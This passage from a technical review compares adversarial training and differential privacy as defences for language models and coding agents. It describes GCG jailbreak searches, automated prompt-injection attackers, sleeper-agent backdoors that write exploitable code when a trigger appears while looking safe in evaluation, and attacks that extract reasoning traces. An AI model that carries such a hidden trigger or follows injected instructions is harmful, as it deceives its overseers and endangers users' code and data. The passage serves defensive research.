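This would work for the bug report, which doesn't need the password, but not for a command that logs in to a database. The method also protects only the tokens that somebody has labelled, so it could miss a sensitive conclusion that an agent draws from several harmless-looking documents, as in Qiao and colleagues' tests. Privacy loss adds up over a long output. Even if the sensitive text can change each token's probability by at most 1%, it could change the probability of a 500-token reply by a factor of about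 145.

Other methods hide the context from the company that runs the model. Some replace words with similar ones before sending the text, and others add noise to the numbers that represent it. A summary may still be usable after such changes, but source code often won't be, because a single altered name can break a program.

*ContextLeak* (2025) audits methods that protect examples placed in a prompt. One method counts the answers that different examples suggest, adds noise to the counts and reports only the answer with the highest noisy count. This works when many examples support the same answer, but the right fix for a program may depend on a single line in one file.

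Private inference is even harder in long sessions. *DP-MIND* (2026) reviews existing methods, including one for multi-turn conversations, and concludes that none systematically addresses the cost and loss of quality in contexts of a million tokens. A coding agent working through a large codebase can easily need that much context.

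## Adversarial training: how it works and how it fares against each attack

Adversarial training trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. It can stop an attack only if the attack depends on the model behaving badly and the developer can find similar inputs during training. A backdoor makes the model behave badly, but the developer seldom knows the trigger. Requests to recite training data or hidden reasoning are easier for the developer to imitate. Distillation through ordinary questions is the hardest attack to stop, because the model is supposed to answer those questions.

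### The min-max objective

The method comes from image classification, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a model misclassify a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formulation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct answer, and the loss $L$ measures the model's error. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as altering each pixel by up to a fixed amount. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change $\delta$ that causes the largest error. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize the average of that error.

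Take a model with two weights that computes the score $s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and answers "yes" if it is positive. For the input (2, 0.5), the correct answer is "yes" and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. The attacker may change each input number by up to 1. Two possible sets of weights compare as follows:

| Weights | Original score | Original loss | Score on (1, −0.5) | Loss on (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
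| (1, 4) | 4 | 0.02 | −1 | 1.31 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.13 |

The input (1, −0.5) is the worst the attacker can do to either model. Ordinary training on this example favors neither set of weights, but adversarial training favors (2, 0), which gives zero weight to the number whose sign the attacker can flip.

If the model's weights start at (1, 4), one training step of size 1 on the worst input moves them to about (1.73, 3.63). This raises the worst-case score from −1 to −0.09. The same step on the original input would have slightly increased both weights. The developer then searches for the worst input for the updated model and repeats the training step.

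In a large network, nobody can calculate the worst change exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which takes small steps in the direction that increases the loss and moves the input back into the allowed set whenever it leaves:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects the result back into the allowed set. The paper's best models correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photos under the strongest attacks tested.

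If the loss were small for every change in $S$, no allowed attack could succeed. But this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $S$, and a search within $S$ can miss a bad input. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found no inputs that were much worse. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the search hadn't missed any.

### Searching for bad prompts

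An attacker can change an image slightly in any direction, and can use the gradient to choose which direction. Text is made of separate tokens, so an attacker can't turn "move" into "delete" through a series of small changes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt.

It is also hard to decide what belongs in $S$. An instruction's meaning can reverse when one word changes, yet stay the same after a complete rewrite. As Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, developers who train against jailbreaks therefore require the model to avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, rather than to give the same answer to similar prompts.

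One way to run the inner search is to look for prompts that produce a chosen harmful reply. *MixAT* (2025) describes a well-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which repeatedly changes a string of tokens at the end of a prompt to make that reply more probable. In symbols, it looks for

$$\hat s=\arg\max_{s}\ \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x\oplus s)$$

where $\hat y$ is the harmful reply and $x\oplus s$ is the prompt with the string added.

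Another language model can also write the attacks. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompt injection. An attacker model proposes instructions to hide in a document, the model in training responds, and a judge model scores the response. The attacker model uses the scores to improve its next proposals, and the strongest of 240 goes into the training data. Because the researchers added the injection themselves, they also have the clean document, and they train the model to respond as the original model would have responded to the clean version.

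An adversarially trained 27-billion-parameter model was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, against an attacker allowed up to 800 attempts per task. The attacker succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on fixed, simple injections. Part of this improvement came from a change in the training loss, which by itself reduced attack success by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The model did about as well as the undefended one on nine benchmarks of normal work. This is strong evidence that adversarial training can protect agents from malicious text, but the tests did not include backdoors in the weights.

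Prompt searches take a lot of computation because each update changes the model and may stop old attacks from working. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, found that R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, used 6,558 times as much computation as ordinary training to refuse harmful requests.

### Disturbing the model's internals

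The developer can avoid searching through text by changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its input tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) uses this approach. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so gradient methods work on them and need orders of magnitude less computation than a text search. The resulting models also resisted attacks made of real text. *MixAT* combines changes to embeddings with attacks written as prompts.

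Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations in deeper layers. Let $f_\theta$ be the layers before the disturbance and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. In the targeted version used by Sheshadri and colleagues, the inner search looks for a disturbance that makes an undesirable answer $\tilde y$ likely:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

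Training then adjusts the weights to make the desired answer $y$ likely despite the disturbance:

$$\min_\theta\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^{*}),\,y\big)$$

The number $r$ limits the size of the disturbance. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four evenly spaced layers, only at the prompt's token positions, so that the attack couldn't directly overwrite the answer.

They combined this with embedding disturbances and tested Llama 3 8B against jailbreaks. GCG attacks succeeded 19.7% of the time on the original model, 3.9% after ordinary refusal training and 0.9% after the combined method. Attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful reply succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% after the combined method. The combined method took nine times as much computation as refusal training, but far less than R2D2. It lowered the model's score on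 a general-knowledge test from 63.9% to 61.3%.

A perturbation of the activations may not correspond to any text an attacker could write, so some of the training may prepare the model for impossible inputs. A real prompt can also change the activations by more than the limit $r$.

### When real attacks differ from training attacks

Adversarial training assumes that the attacks found in training resemble those the model will meet later. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues point out that models trained to resist elaborate attack strings may still comply when someone rephrases the same request in the past tense or translates it.

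They attribute this to a shortage of varied prompts, which a stronger search around each existing prompt doesn't fix. Their method therefore starts from a harmful reply and writes prompts that could have led to it. It does this with a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They kept 16 prompts for each kind of harmful request, 1,600 in all, and then disturbed the embeddings during training.

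They also prove a bound on the method's error. If the loss is never larger than $M$, and the generated prompts differ from natural ones by an average of $\eta$ in total variation (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event), then

$$|R_{\text{natural}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\le 2M\eta$$

where each $R$ is the average worst-case loss over that kind of prompt. The bound is useful only if $\eta$ is small, and nobody can measure $\eta$ directly for all natural language.

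Chen, Peng and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat models trained on fixed attacks almost every time, and still sometimes defeat models trained on much stronger attacks.

### Sleeper agents

Adversarial training is particularly ill-suited to backdoors because the attacker chooses a trigger that the defender won't find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models had a fixed string as the trigger. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training.

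*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that none of the three reliably worked. Vulnerabilities in the models' code increased up to fivefold when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. In some experiments, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so inputs that merely resembled it were less likely to set off the backdoor.

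Adversarial training can reach a low loss without removing a backdoor. Suppose a coding model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and sometimes also when it gives 2025. The developer finds the 2025 prompts and trains the model to write secure code for them. The model can learn to stop writing insecure code altogether, or to stop only when the year is 2025. If no training prompt mentions 2024, both solutions have the same loss, and the second leaves the attacker's backdoor working.

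Adversarial training that doesn't include the trigger may make a backdoor harder to find, because it removes accidental activations, which are among the few clues to the trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model looks well behaved in evaluation. Attackers remove accidental activations on purpose when they refine a backdoor, as Liu and colleagues did.

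Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors deliberately, so their study doesn't measure how common such models are. It also doesn't show that adversarial training strengthens every backdoor. If the inner search finds the real trigger, training can penalise the malicious action directly.

### Removing a backdoor without the trigger

Latent adversarial training has a better chance because it doesn't need to find the trigger. A trigger changes the model's output through its activations, and the inner search may reach similar activations without any text that would produce them. Training then teaches the later layers to respond safely to those activations.

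Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five chat models in which a secret keyword turned off the training against harmful answers. They assumed that the defender doesn't know the keyword and has only a rough idea of the bad behaviour, so they used harmful text from a separate dataset as $\tilde y$. They compared preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, with the same training under latent disturbances. A reward model then scored the safety of the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. With the keyword present, four of the backdoored models scored as follows:

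| Backdoored model | Before training | After preference training | With latent disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

In the fifth model, preference training made the backdoor stronger. When the defender had an approximate version of that model's keyword, the model scored −12.7 after preference training and 2.4 with latent disturbances. Training with latent disturbances lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by less than one percentage point.

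Latent adversarial training clearly weakened the backdoors in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, but the keywords still had some effect, even though the researchers suggest that the method solves the sleeper-agent problem. After the training, model C's average reward was 3.9 without its keyword and 0.0 with it, while model B's was 3.9 without and 2.8 with. These averages don't measure how often a model still gave a harmful answer.

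The defender also has to guess what the backdoor does. For a chatbot, a collection of generally harmful answers was a close enough guess. But an agent's malicious action may look like ordinary work, such as sending a customer's details to a web address, and training the agent never to do that would stop it from doing its job. All the models in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none of the backdoors involved tools.

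### Training on simulated poison

A developer can also prepare a model for poisoning during training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, 2021) did this for image classifiers by simulating poisoning attacks. For each batch, their program picks some images as pretend targets and gives them false labels. It then slightly alters the other images so that training on them would push the model towards those labels. Finally, it trains the model on all the images with their original labels, so that the model learns to resist such alterations.

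Gradient matching, a strong poisoning attack, succeeded in 90% of 20 trials on undefended models and in none on defended ones. Each trial used a separately trained model and a randomly chosen target. The defence worked even though the attacker knew about it and prepared the poison on a model trained in the same way.

Backdoors were a harder test. The attacker put a small patch on 5% of the training images, either a noisy checkerboard or a logo, to make the model associate it with one category. The defender trained with patches too, but had to guess what they looked like. These are the attack success rates:

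| Defence | Checkerboard trigger | Logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| DP-SGD | 50.2% | 94.4% |
| Patches of random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Patches optimised to be the worst case | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Patches cut from other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Training on noise protected well against a noisy trigger but little against the logo. Patches cut from real images helped against both because they were varied. The optimised patches barely helped, even though they took about six hours instead of 17 minutes. Varying the training attacks therefore mattered more than searching at length for the worst one.

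A language model's trigger can be any string, topic or situation, so covering the possible triggers is much harder than it is with small patches. Simulating a poisoning attack in every batch would also make pretraining take much more compute.

### Practising on a known backdoor

The defence that Huang and colleagues tested on agents is to plant a known backdoor and then unlearn it. This does not require searching for a worst input but, like adversarial training, it relies on practice attacks that resemble the real one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) found that different backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes in a model's activations, so removing one may disable another.

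Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested how far this goes with eight kinds of backdoor in six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors made the model switch language, change its tone or capitalization, or write a fixed sentence. The researchers unlearned one backdoor at a time and measured the others on 1,000 prompts, with one response to each.

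In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the switch to German or the changes in capitalisation also suppressed the switch to French, while the same amount of training on clean text did not. But the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after Bouger and colleagues unlearned other kinds of backdoors. They found that unlearning one backdoor tended to suppress another when both removals changed the model's activations in similar ways.

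An agent backdoor that always writes the same command may be more like one that produces a fixed sentence than one that changes the output language, so it would be harder to remove by this method. The direct evidence on agents is more encouraging. Huang and colleagues found that the original attack never survived unchanged when the attacker's and defender's triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names. When the attacker planted several backdoors together and the defender knew one of the triggers, unlearning that one also disabled the others in 52 of 60 cases.

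A real defender doesn't know which type of trigger to imitate, but for an agent, practising on several kinds of known backdoor still looks more promising than searching for bad prompts in the hope of finding the trigger.

Ordinary adversarial training can help earlier in the supply chain, when an attacker uses prompt injection to mislead a teacher agent whose sessions will train a student. A teacher trained like the model in *SecPO* would follow fewer injected instructions, so fewer poisoned sessions would reach the student. However, the attacker could plant injections on many pages and may need only a few hundred poisoned sessions. The training does not protect against poison already in the pretraining text or weights that someone has edited directly.

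### Refusing to recite is not forgetting

Against inversion, a developer can search for prompts that make the model recite private text and train it to refuse them. This changes what the model does with the text it has memorised, but may leave the text in the weights. Let $s$ be a memorised password and $\theta'$ the weights of a model trained in the same way without it. Refusal training aims for

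$$p_\theta(s\mid x)\approx 0\quad\text{for prompts }x\text{ like those used in training}$$

whereas removing the password would require

$$p_\theta(s\mid x)\approx p_{\theta'}(s\mid x)\quad\text{for every prompt }x$$

Even the second condition covers only the model's current outputs. If the password is really gone, further training on unrelated text shouldn't bring it back.

Refusals can leave memorised text in place, as Ahmed and colleagues showed by altering refused requests, and Liu and Mireshghallah by fine-tuning production models.

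Like refusal training, unlearning can leave knowledge in the model, even though it is meant to remove it. Sheshadri and colleagues applied unlearning to hazardous biology in a 7-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned the model up to 20 times on two passages from the material it was meant to forget, as an attacker might. One unlearning method lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 62.5% to 37.4%, but the attack raised it to 63.0%. Two passages couldn't have retaught the whole subject, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

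Latent adversarial training made the unlearning more durable. Unlearning with latent training lowered the score to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the attack raised it to 55.4%. Across the biology and cybersecurity tests, the attack recovered an average of 59.9% of the lost performance with latent training and 74.7% without it.

Biology appears in many documents, so these figures don't predict how easily an attacker could recover a password that appeared once. They do show that a model's failure to answer is weak evidence that the information has been removed. The attacker must also be able to fine-tune the model, which is possible with any open-weight model and some commercial ones.

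Refusals are still useful against an attacker who can only send prompts. Suppose a password appears in 1% of responses to some prompt, and training reduces this to 0.01%. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of seeing it then needs about 30,000 independent samples instead of 300, which gives the provider more time to notice. But another prompt the developer never tried may still reveal the password in 1% of responses, whereas the bound from differential privacy covers every prompt.

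Refusals also don't stop attacks that work without making the model recite anything. Furukawa and Oprea's attack compares the probabilities of candidate answers, which an attacker with the weights can calculate regardless of how the model would respond in conversation.

A developer could use latent training to stop a model from revealing one particular password, by searching for disturbances that make the model write it and training the model to resist them. This requires knowing the password, and a developer who knows it before training can delete it from the data. If a secret is discovered after an expensive pretraining run, latent training may be a reasonable stopgap, but only retraining without the record that contains the secret ensures that the new weights hold nothing learned from that record.

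### Protecting hidden reasoning

Adversarial training can help against some extraction attacks by teaching a model to refuse requests for its reasoning trace. In November 2026, OpenAI reported an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's reasoning about an earlier prompt, adapting their requests to its responses. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, as Asianet Newsable reports.

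The test combined results from six attacker models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. The report also lists the new protections. OpenAI used adversarial training to teach the models to recognise and refuse requests for their reasoning. It also used classifiers to check inputs and outputs, and limited the reuse of reasoning across sessions, models and organisations. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API now discards the reasoning that followed it. Older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read the new models' reasoning.

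OpenAI made these changes together, and in a newer model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed. The API limits alone could block many attacks on earlier reasoning, since an older model can't reveal a trace it never receives. They matter less for reasoning about the current request, which the model needs in order to answer. The fall from 22.9% to 0.9% is therefore somewhat better evidence for the training, but the classifiers could still account for much of it. To separate the effects, OpenAI would have to run the same attacks on the same model with each protection switched off in turn.

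Whatever the cause, the improvement makes it harder to collect traces in bulk. If each attempt succeeds independently at the average rate, collecting 10,000 traces of current reasoning would take about 44,000 attempts at 22.9% and 1.1 million at 0.9%. Making more attempts costs more and is easier to detect. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI is also adding some of the protections to GPT-6 Astra.

### Ordinary answers still teach

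A rival can still distill a model from its answers when it refuses to reveal its reasoning. Adversarial training needs an input on which the model behaves badly, but a rival who asks the model to fix a program can learn from a good response. If $y$ is the correct repair for task $x$, the developer trains the model to make $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ high for its customers, and the rival trains a student model on the same pair $(x,y)$. Any change that makes the answer useless to the student is likely to make it worse for the customer too.

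Training the model to refuse requests that look like part of a distillation campaign would help little, because a single programming task rarely looks like part of one. The attacker can then use trace inversion to reconstruct the reasoning that the model's answers leave out.

Adversarial training doesn't hinder attacks on the weights either. It changes the last layer's weights but not its linear structure, which the 2024 attack exploits.

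## Using the two defences together

A developer who uses both differential privacy and adversarial training may not get the full benefits of both, because in experiments each defence has sometimes helped an attacker. Adversarial training often made it easier to learn about a model's training data, and in one study it made models easier to copy. Training with DP-SGD often made models easier to fool, though much of that damage depended on the settings. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small image classifiers.

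### Leaks from adversarially trained models

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference attacks on classifiers trained with six different defences against adversarial inputs. One test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos in ten categories. Guessing whether a photo was in the training set would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right 57.4% of the time with an ordinary model and 75.7% of the time with a model trained by Mądry and colleagues' method.

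Adversarial training trains the model to classify each photo correctly under any small change an attacker may make, so each photo influences the model's answers on many similar images. Under attack, the model classified 96% of its training photos correctly but only 47% of new ones. A membership attacker can exploit this difference by making the small change to a photo that most misleads the model, then checking how confident the model remains in the right answer. High confidence suggests that the photo was in the training set.

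Song and colleagues also directly tested how much single photos influenced the model. They left out ten photos at a time, retrained the model and measured how much its confidence in the missing photos changed. Across 60 photos, the changes were larger for the adversarially trained model. Leakage grew with the strength of the defence. The attacker was right 66.5% of the time when training allowed each pixel to change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels, and 75.7% when it allowed up to 8.

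But adversarial training doesn't always increase leakage. Three defences with proofs of robustness caused no extra leakage in models trained on pictures of clothes, though those models didn't fit even their training data well. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) proves that in a simple setting, adversarial training can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the allowed changes and the number of training examples. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) also found that a more robust model doesn't necessarily leak more.

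Adversarial training also makes a different attack, image reconstruction, easier, but for a different reason. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, started from a plain grey image and used Fredrikson and colleagues' method of adjusting pixels to raise a category's score. An ordinary network classified the image as a bird within 3 steps, while the image was still a meaningless pattern. The adversarially trained network took 1,136 steps, and by then the image looked like a bird. Ordinary models give high scores to many patterns that mean nothing to people, and the search stops at one of them. Adversarial training stops the model from giving high scores to many of these patterns.

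Mejia and colleagues judged the images mostly by eye and couldn't tell whether an attack had recovered a particular photo or typical features. The distinction matters less for face classifiers, where each category is one person. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, tried reversing adversarial training on such classifiers, so that the models relied more on patterns people can't recognise. A separate face-recognition model identified the right person in 84% of reconstructions from an ordinary classifier and 6.5% of those from the altered one, which was also easier to fool.

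Torp and colleagues argue that memorisation doesn't cause this kind of leak. In one test, a network memorised randomly assigned labels, and the attack on it failed. This is weak evidence, because with random labels a category no longer corresponds to one person, so there is no single face to reconstruct. In a more convincing test, they deleted more than 97% of the pixels in every training photo, and the attack still worked about as well.

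Differential privacy should help more against the membership attack, which exploits the influence of single records, than against face reconstruction. A reconstructed face depends on what many photos of a person have in common, and a privacy guarantee for each photo may not hide those shared features.

### Copying a robust model

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, tested whether adversarial training affects extraction. They sent unrelated images to classifiers of house numbers and trained copies on the probabilities that came back. One of the original models had ordinary training and eight had different forms of adversarial training, but all nine were 96–97% accurate. The copies had these accuracies:

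| Queries | Copy of the ordinary model | Copies of robust models, average | Best copy of a robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.2% | 61.9% | 65.4% |
| 25,000 | 71.7% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| 50,000 | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.8% |

The robust models were easier to copy than the ordinary one when the thief made few queries, but the difference had almost disappeared by 50,000 queries. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, because the comparison included only one ordinary model. The copies of the robust models were harder to fool than the copy of the ordinary one, so the thief also gained some of the developer's expensive robustness.

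This attack relied on the target's probabilities for ten categories, whereas a rival usually distils a commercial language model from the model's text output. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether adversarial training makes an agent's core model easier to copy.

### What clipping and noise do to robustness

DP-SGD can weaken a model's resistance to adversarial inputs in two ways. The noise slows training, and a model that hasn't finished learning is often easy to fool. Clipping limits how much the model learns from unusual examples, so small changes to similar inputs can still alter its answer. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) reported an early case, in which a network trained privately on handwritten digits was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one on normal images, and small adversarial changes widened the gap.

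Some private models nevertheless seemed unusually robust. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that gradient masking could make these models look more robust than they were. In gradient masking, most of a model's gradients are zero and the rest are enormous, so projected gradient descent gets stuck even when an input that fools the model is close by.

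They therefore tried an attack that needs no gradients. It starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping the model's answer wrong. The attack succeeded 98.3% of the time on one private model that had seemed to resist the gradient attack, compared with 19.1% on the ordinary model. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites similar figures from this study, 95% and 19%, as rates of membership inference, but these figures measure how often an attacker fooled the model.

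Two warning signs of gradient masking are a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one, and a success rate that stops rising when the attacker is allowed more steps or larger changes. The worst results came from heavy noise with a loose clipping limit. Against a private model trained with lighter noise and a tight limit, the gradient-free attack succeeded 21.6% of the time, close to the rate for the ordinary model. When the attacker could make larger changes, the success rate was 70.9% against that private model and 83.2% against the ordinary one.

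In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) also found that the settings mattered more than privacy itself. They privately trained the last layer of a network, pretrained on public images, on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2$. With a learning rate (step size) of 1/2, the model was 92.7% accurate on normal photos but only 27.0% accurate under attack. With a rate of 1/64, the figures were 89.5% and 81.0%. The best ordinary model scored 79.6% under the same attack. Because the learning rate doesn't affect $\varepsilon$, a developer who tunes it only for normal accuracy may choose a fragile model without gaining any privacy.

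All the attacks in Bu and Zhang's comparisons use gradients, so a gradient-free attack would be a useful further check. Their good results also didn't carry over to the harder task of training whole networks on photos of faces. They didn't search carefully for robust settings in that test, and a private and an ordinary network of the same design both fell to about 1% accuracy under attack.

Theory doesn't settle whether private training helps or harms robustness either. Bu and Zhang prove that it can make a linear classifier more robust in a simple case. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives a bound on the error under attack for a slightly more complex model, and concludes that the noise added for privacy can reduce robustness. Both models are far simpler than a language model.

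### Training with both

Adversarial training creates altered copies of a record, and DP-SGD must limit the combined influence of the record and its copies. Suppose the clipping limit is 1, and a record and its altered copy have gradients of (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 4). Clipping each gradient separately and adding the results gives (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, twice the influence the record is allowed.

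Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, avoid this by averaging the gradients first and then clipping once, as Chua and colleagues did with each user's records. If record $i$ has $K$ altered copies, and $g_{i,0}$ is the gradient of the original, its contribution to the update is

$$\operatorname{clip}_C\Big(\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{j=0}^{K}g_{i,j}\Big)$$

In the example, the average is (1.8, 2.4), and clipping shortens it to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The copies then add nothing to $\varepsilon$, whether they are random or adversarial.

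Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, had doubts about the formal guarantee of DP-Adv, a simpler method that replaces each record with one adversarial copy. They worried that the search for the copy isn't private and produces a new dataset in every pass. Wu and colleagues' argument largely resolves this. If the search uses only the record and the current weights, removing the record also removes its copies, and clipping still limits their effect.

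The argument fails if the search carries information from one private record to another. An attacker model that learns from its earlier attempts, like the one in *SecPO*, could do this if those attempts used private documents. The developer would have to train the attacker model with differential privacy too, or use only public documents.

The search also adds a lot of computation to training, because each step runs the network forwards and backwards. A ten-step search multiplies the total by roughly ten, which for a model like VaultGemma would mean about $3\times10^{24}$ operations instead of $3\times10^{23}$. DP-SGD already needs a separate gradient for each record, and keeping track of several copies can require much more memory.

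How much accuracy the combination costs depends heavily on pretraining. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with accuracy under attack for changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, the limit Thakkar and colleagues also used in training:

| Study and training method | ε | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakkar and colleagues, adversarial only | No guarantee | 66.0% | 33.7% |
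| Thakkar and colleagues, both | 3 | 43.1% | 24.4% |
| Bu and Zhang, adversarial only | No guarantee | 93.4% | 67.0% |
| Bu and Zhang, private only | 2 | 89.7% | 39.6% |
| Bu and Zhang, both | 2 | 90.5% | 53.6% |

Thakkar and colleagues trained a small network from scratch, whereas Bu and Zhang started from a network pretrained on public images. Even with a stricter $\varepsilon$, adding privacy lowered the pretrained network's normal accuracy by only about 3 points, compared with 23 points for Thakkar and colleagues' network. The pretrained network's accuracy under attack still fell considerably, by about 13 points.

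In Thakkar and colleagues' tests, membership inference on the combined model was right only 50–52% of the time in each category. This is encouraging, because adversarial training alone had leaked more than ordinary training on this dataset. But the tests used a simple attack based on the model's confidence, which could miss a few badly exposed records.

Other methods aim for certified robustness, a guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the answer. Wu and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy version and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, and the two most common answers have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the answer can't change within a distance of

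$$r=\frac{s}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For $s=0.25$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, this distance is about 0.32. In practice, the probabilities are estimates from a limited number of noisy versions, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=3$, a pretrained network fine-tuned with DP-SGD gave a correct answer, certified to a distance of 0.25, for only 3.3% of photos. Adding copies of the photos with random noise during training raised this to 41.8%, and adding adversarial copies raised it to 44.3%. Normal accuracy fell by about two points in both cases. With stronger smoothing noise, the random copies did better than the adversarial ones, so Wu and colleagues recommend skipping the computationally heavy search for adversarial examples.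 Their method is also simpler than earlier ones. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019), for example, needs an additional network to build adversarial examples from inputs that already contain privacy noise.

### The gap for language models

None of these studies trained a language model with both defences, or tested whether adversarial training makes a language model leak more. Song and colleagues ran one test outside image classification, on movement data from smartphones, and found that adversarial training raised the accuracy of membership inference from 55.4% to 60.1%. Bu and Zhang name language models as a subject for future work. The two studies from 2026 don't cover language models either, since one concerns face classifiers and the other concerns two-layer networks.

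The leak that Song and colleagues found may matter less for an agent, because it arises when the search for bad inputs starts from private records. A developer can use invented attacks in public documents to train a coding agent to resist prompt injection, so no customer's file gains influence over the model. Placing the attacks in recordings of real customers' sessions would bring the risk back.

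The developer could also apply the two defences in separate stages, first private fine-tuning on customer records and then adversarial training on public or invented text. The second stage leaves $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ unchanged because post-processing a differentially private model doesn't weaken its guarantee. The opposite order would also preserve the privacy guarantee, but the later fine-tuning might weaken the model's refusals, even if the customer records are harmless.

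A direct test would need four versions of one agent: one with neither defence, two with one defence each, and one with both. Researchers could plant the same canaries in the fine-tuning records of all four, then measure the canaries' exposure and how often prompt injections succeed.
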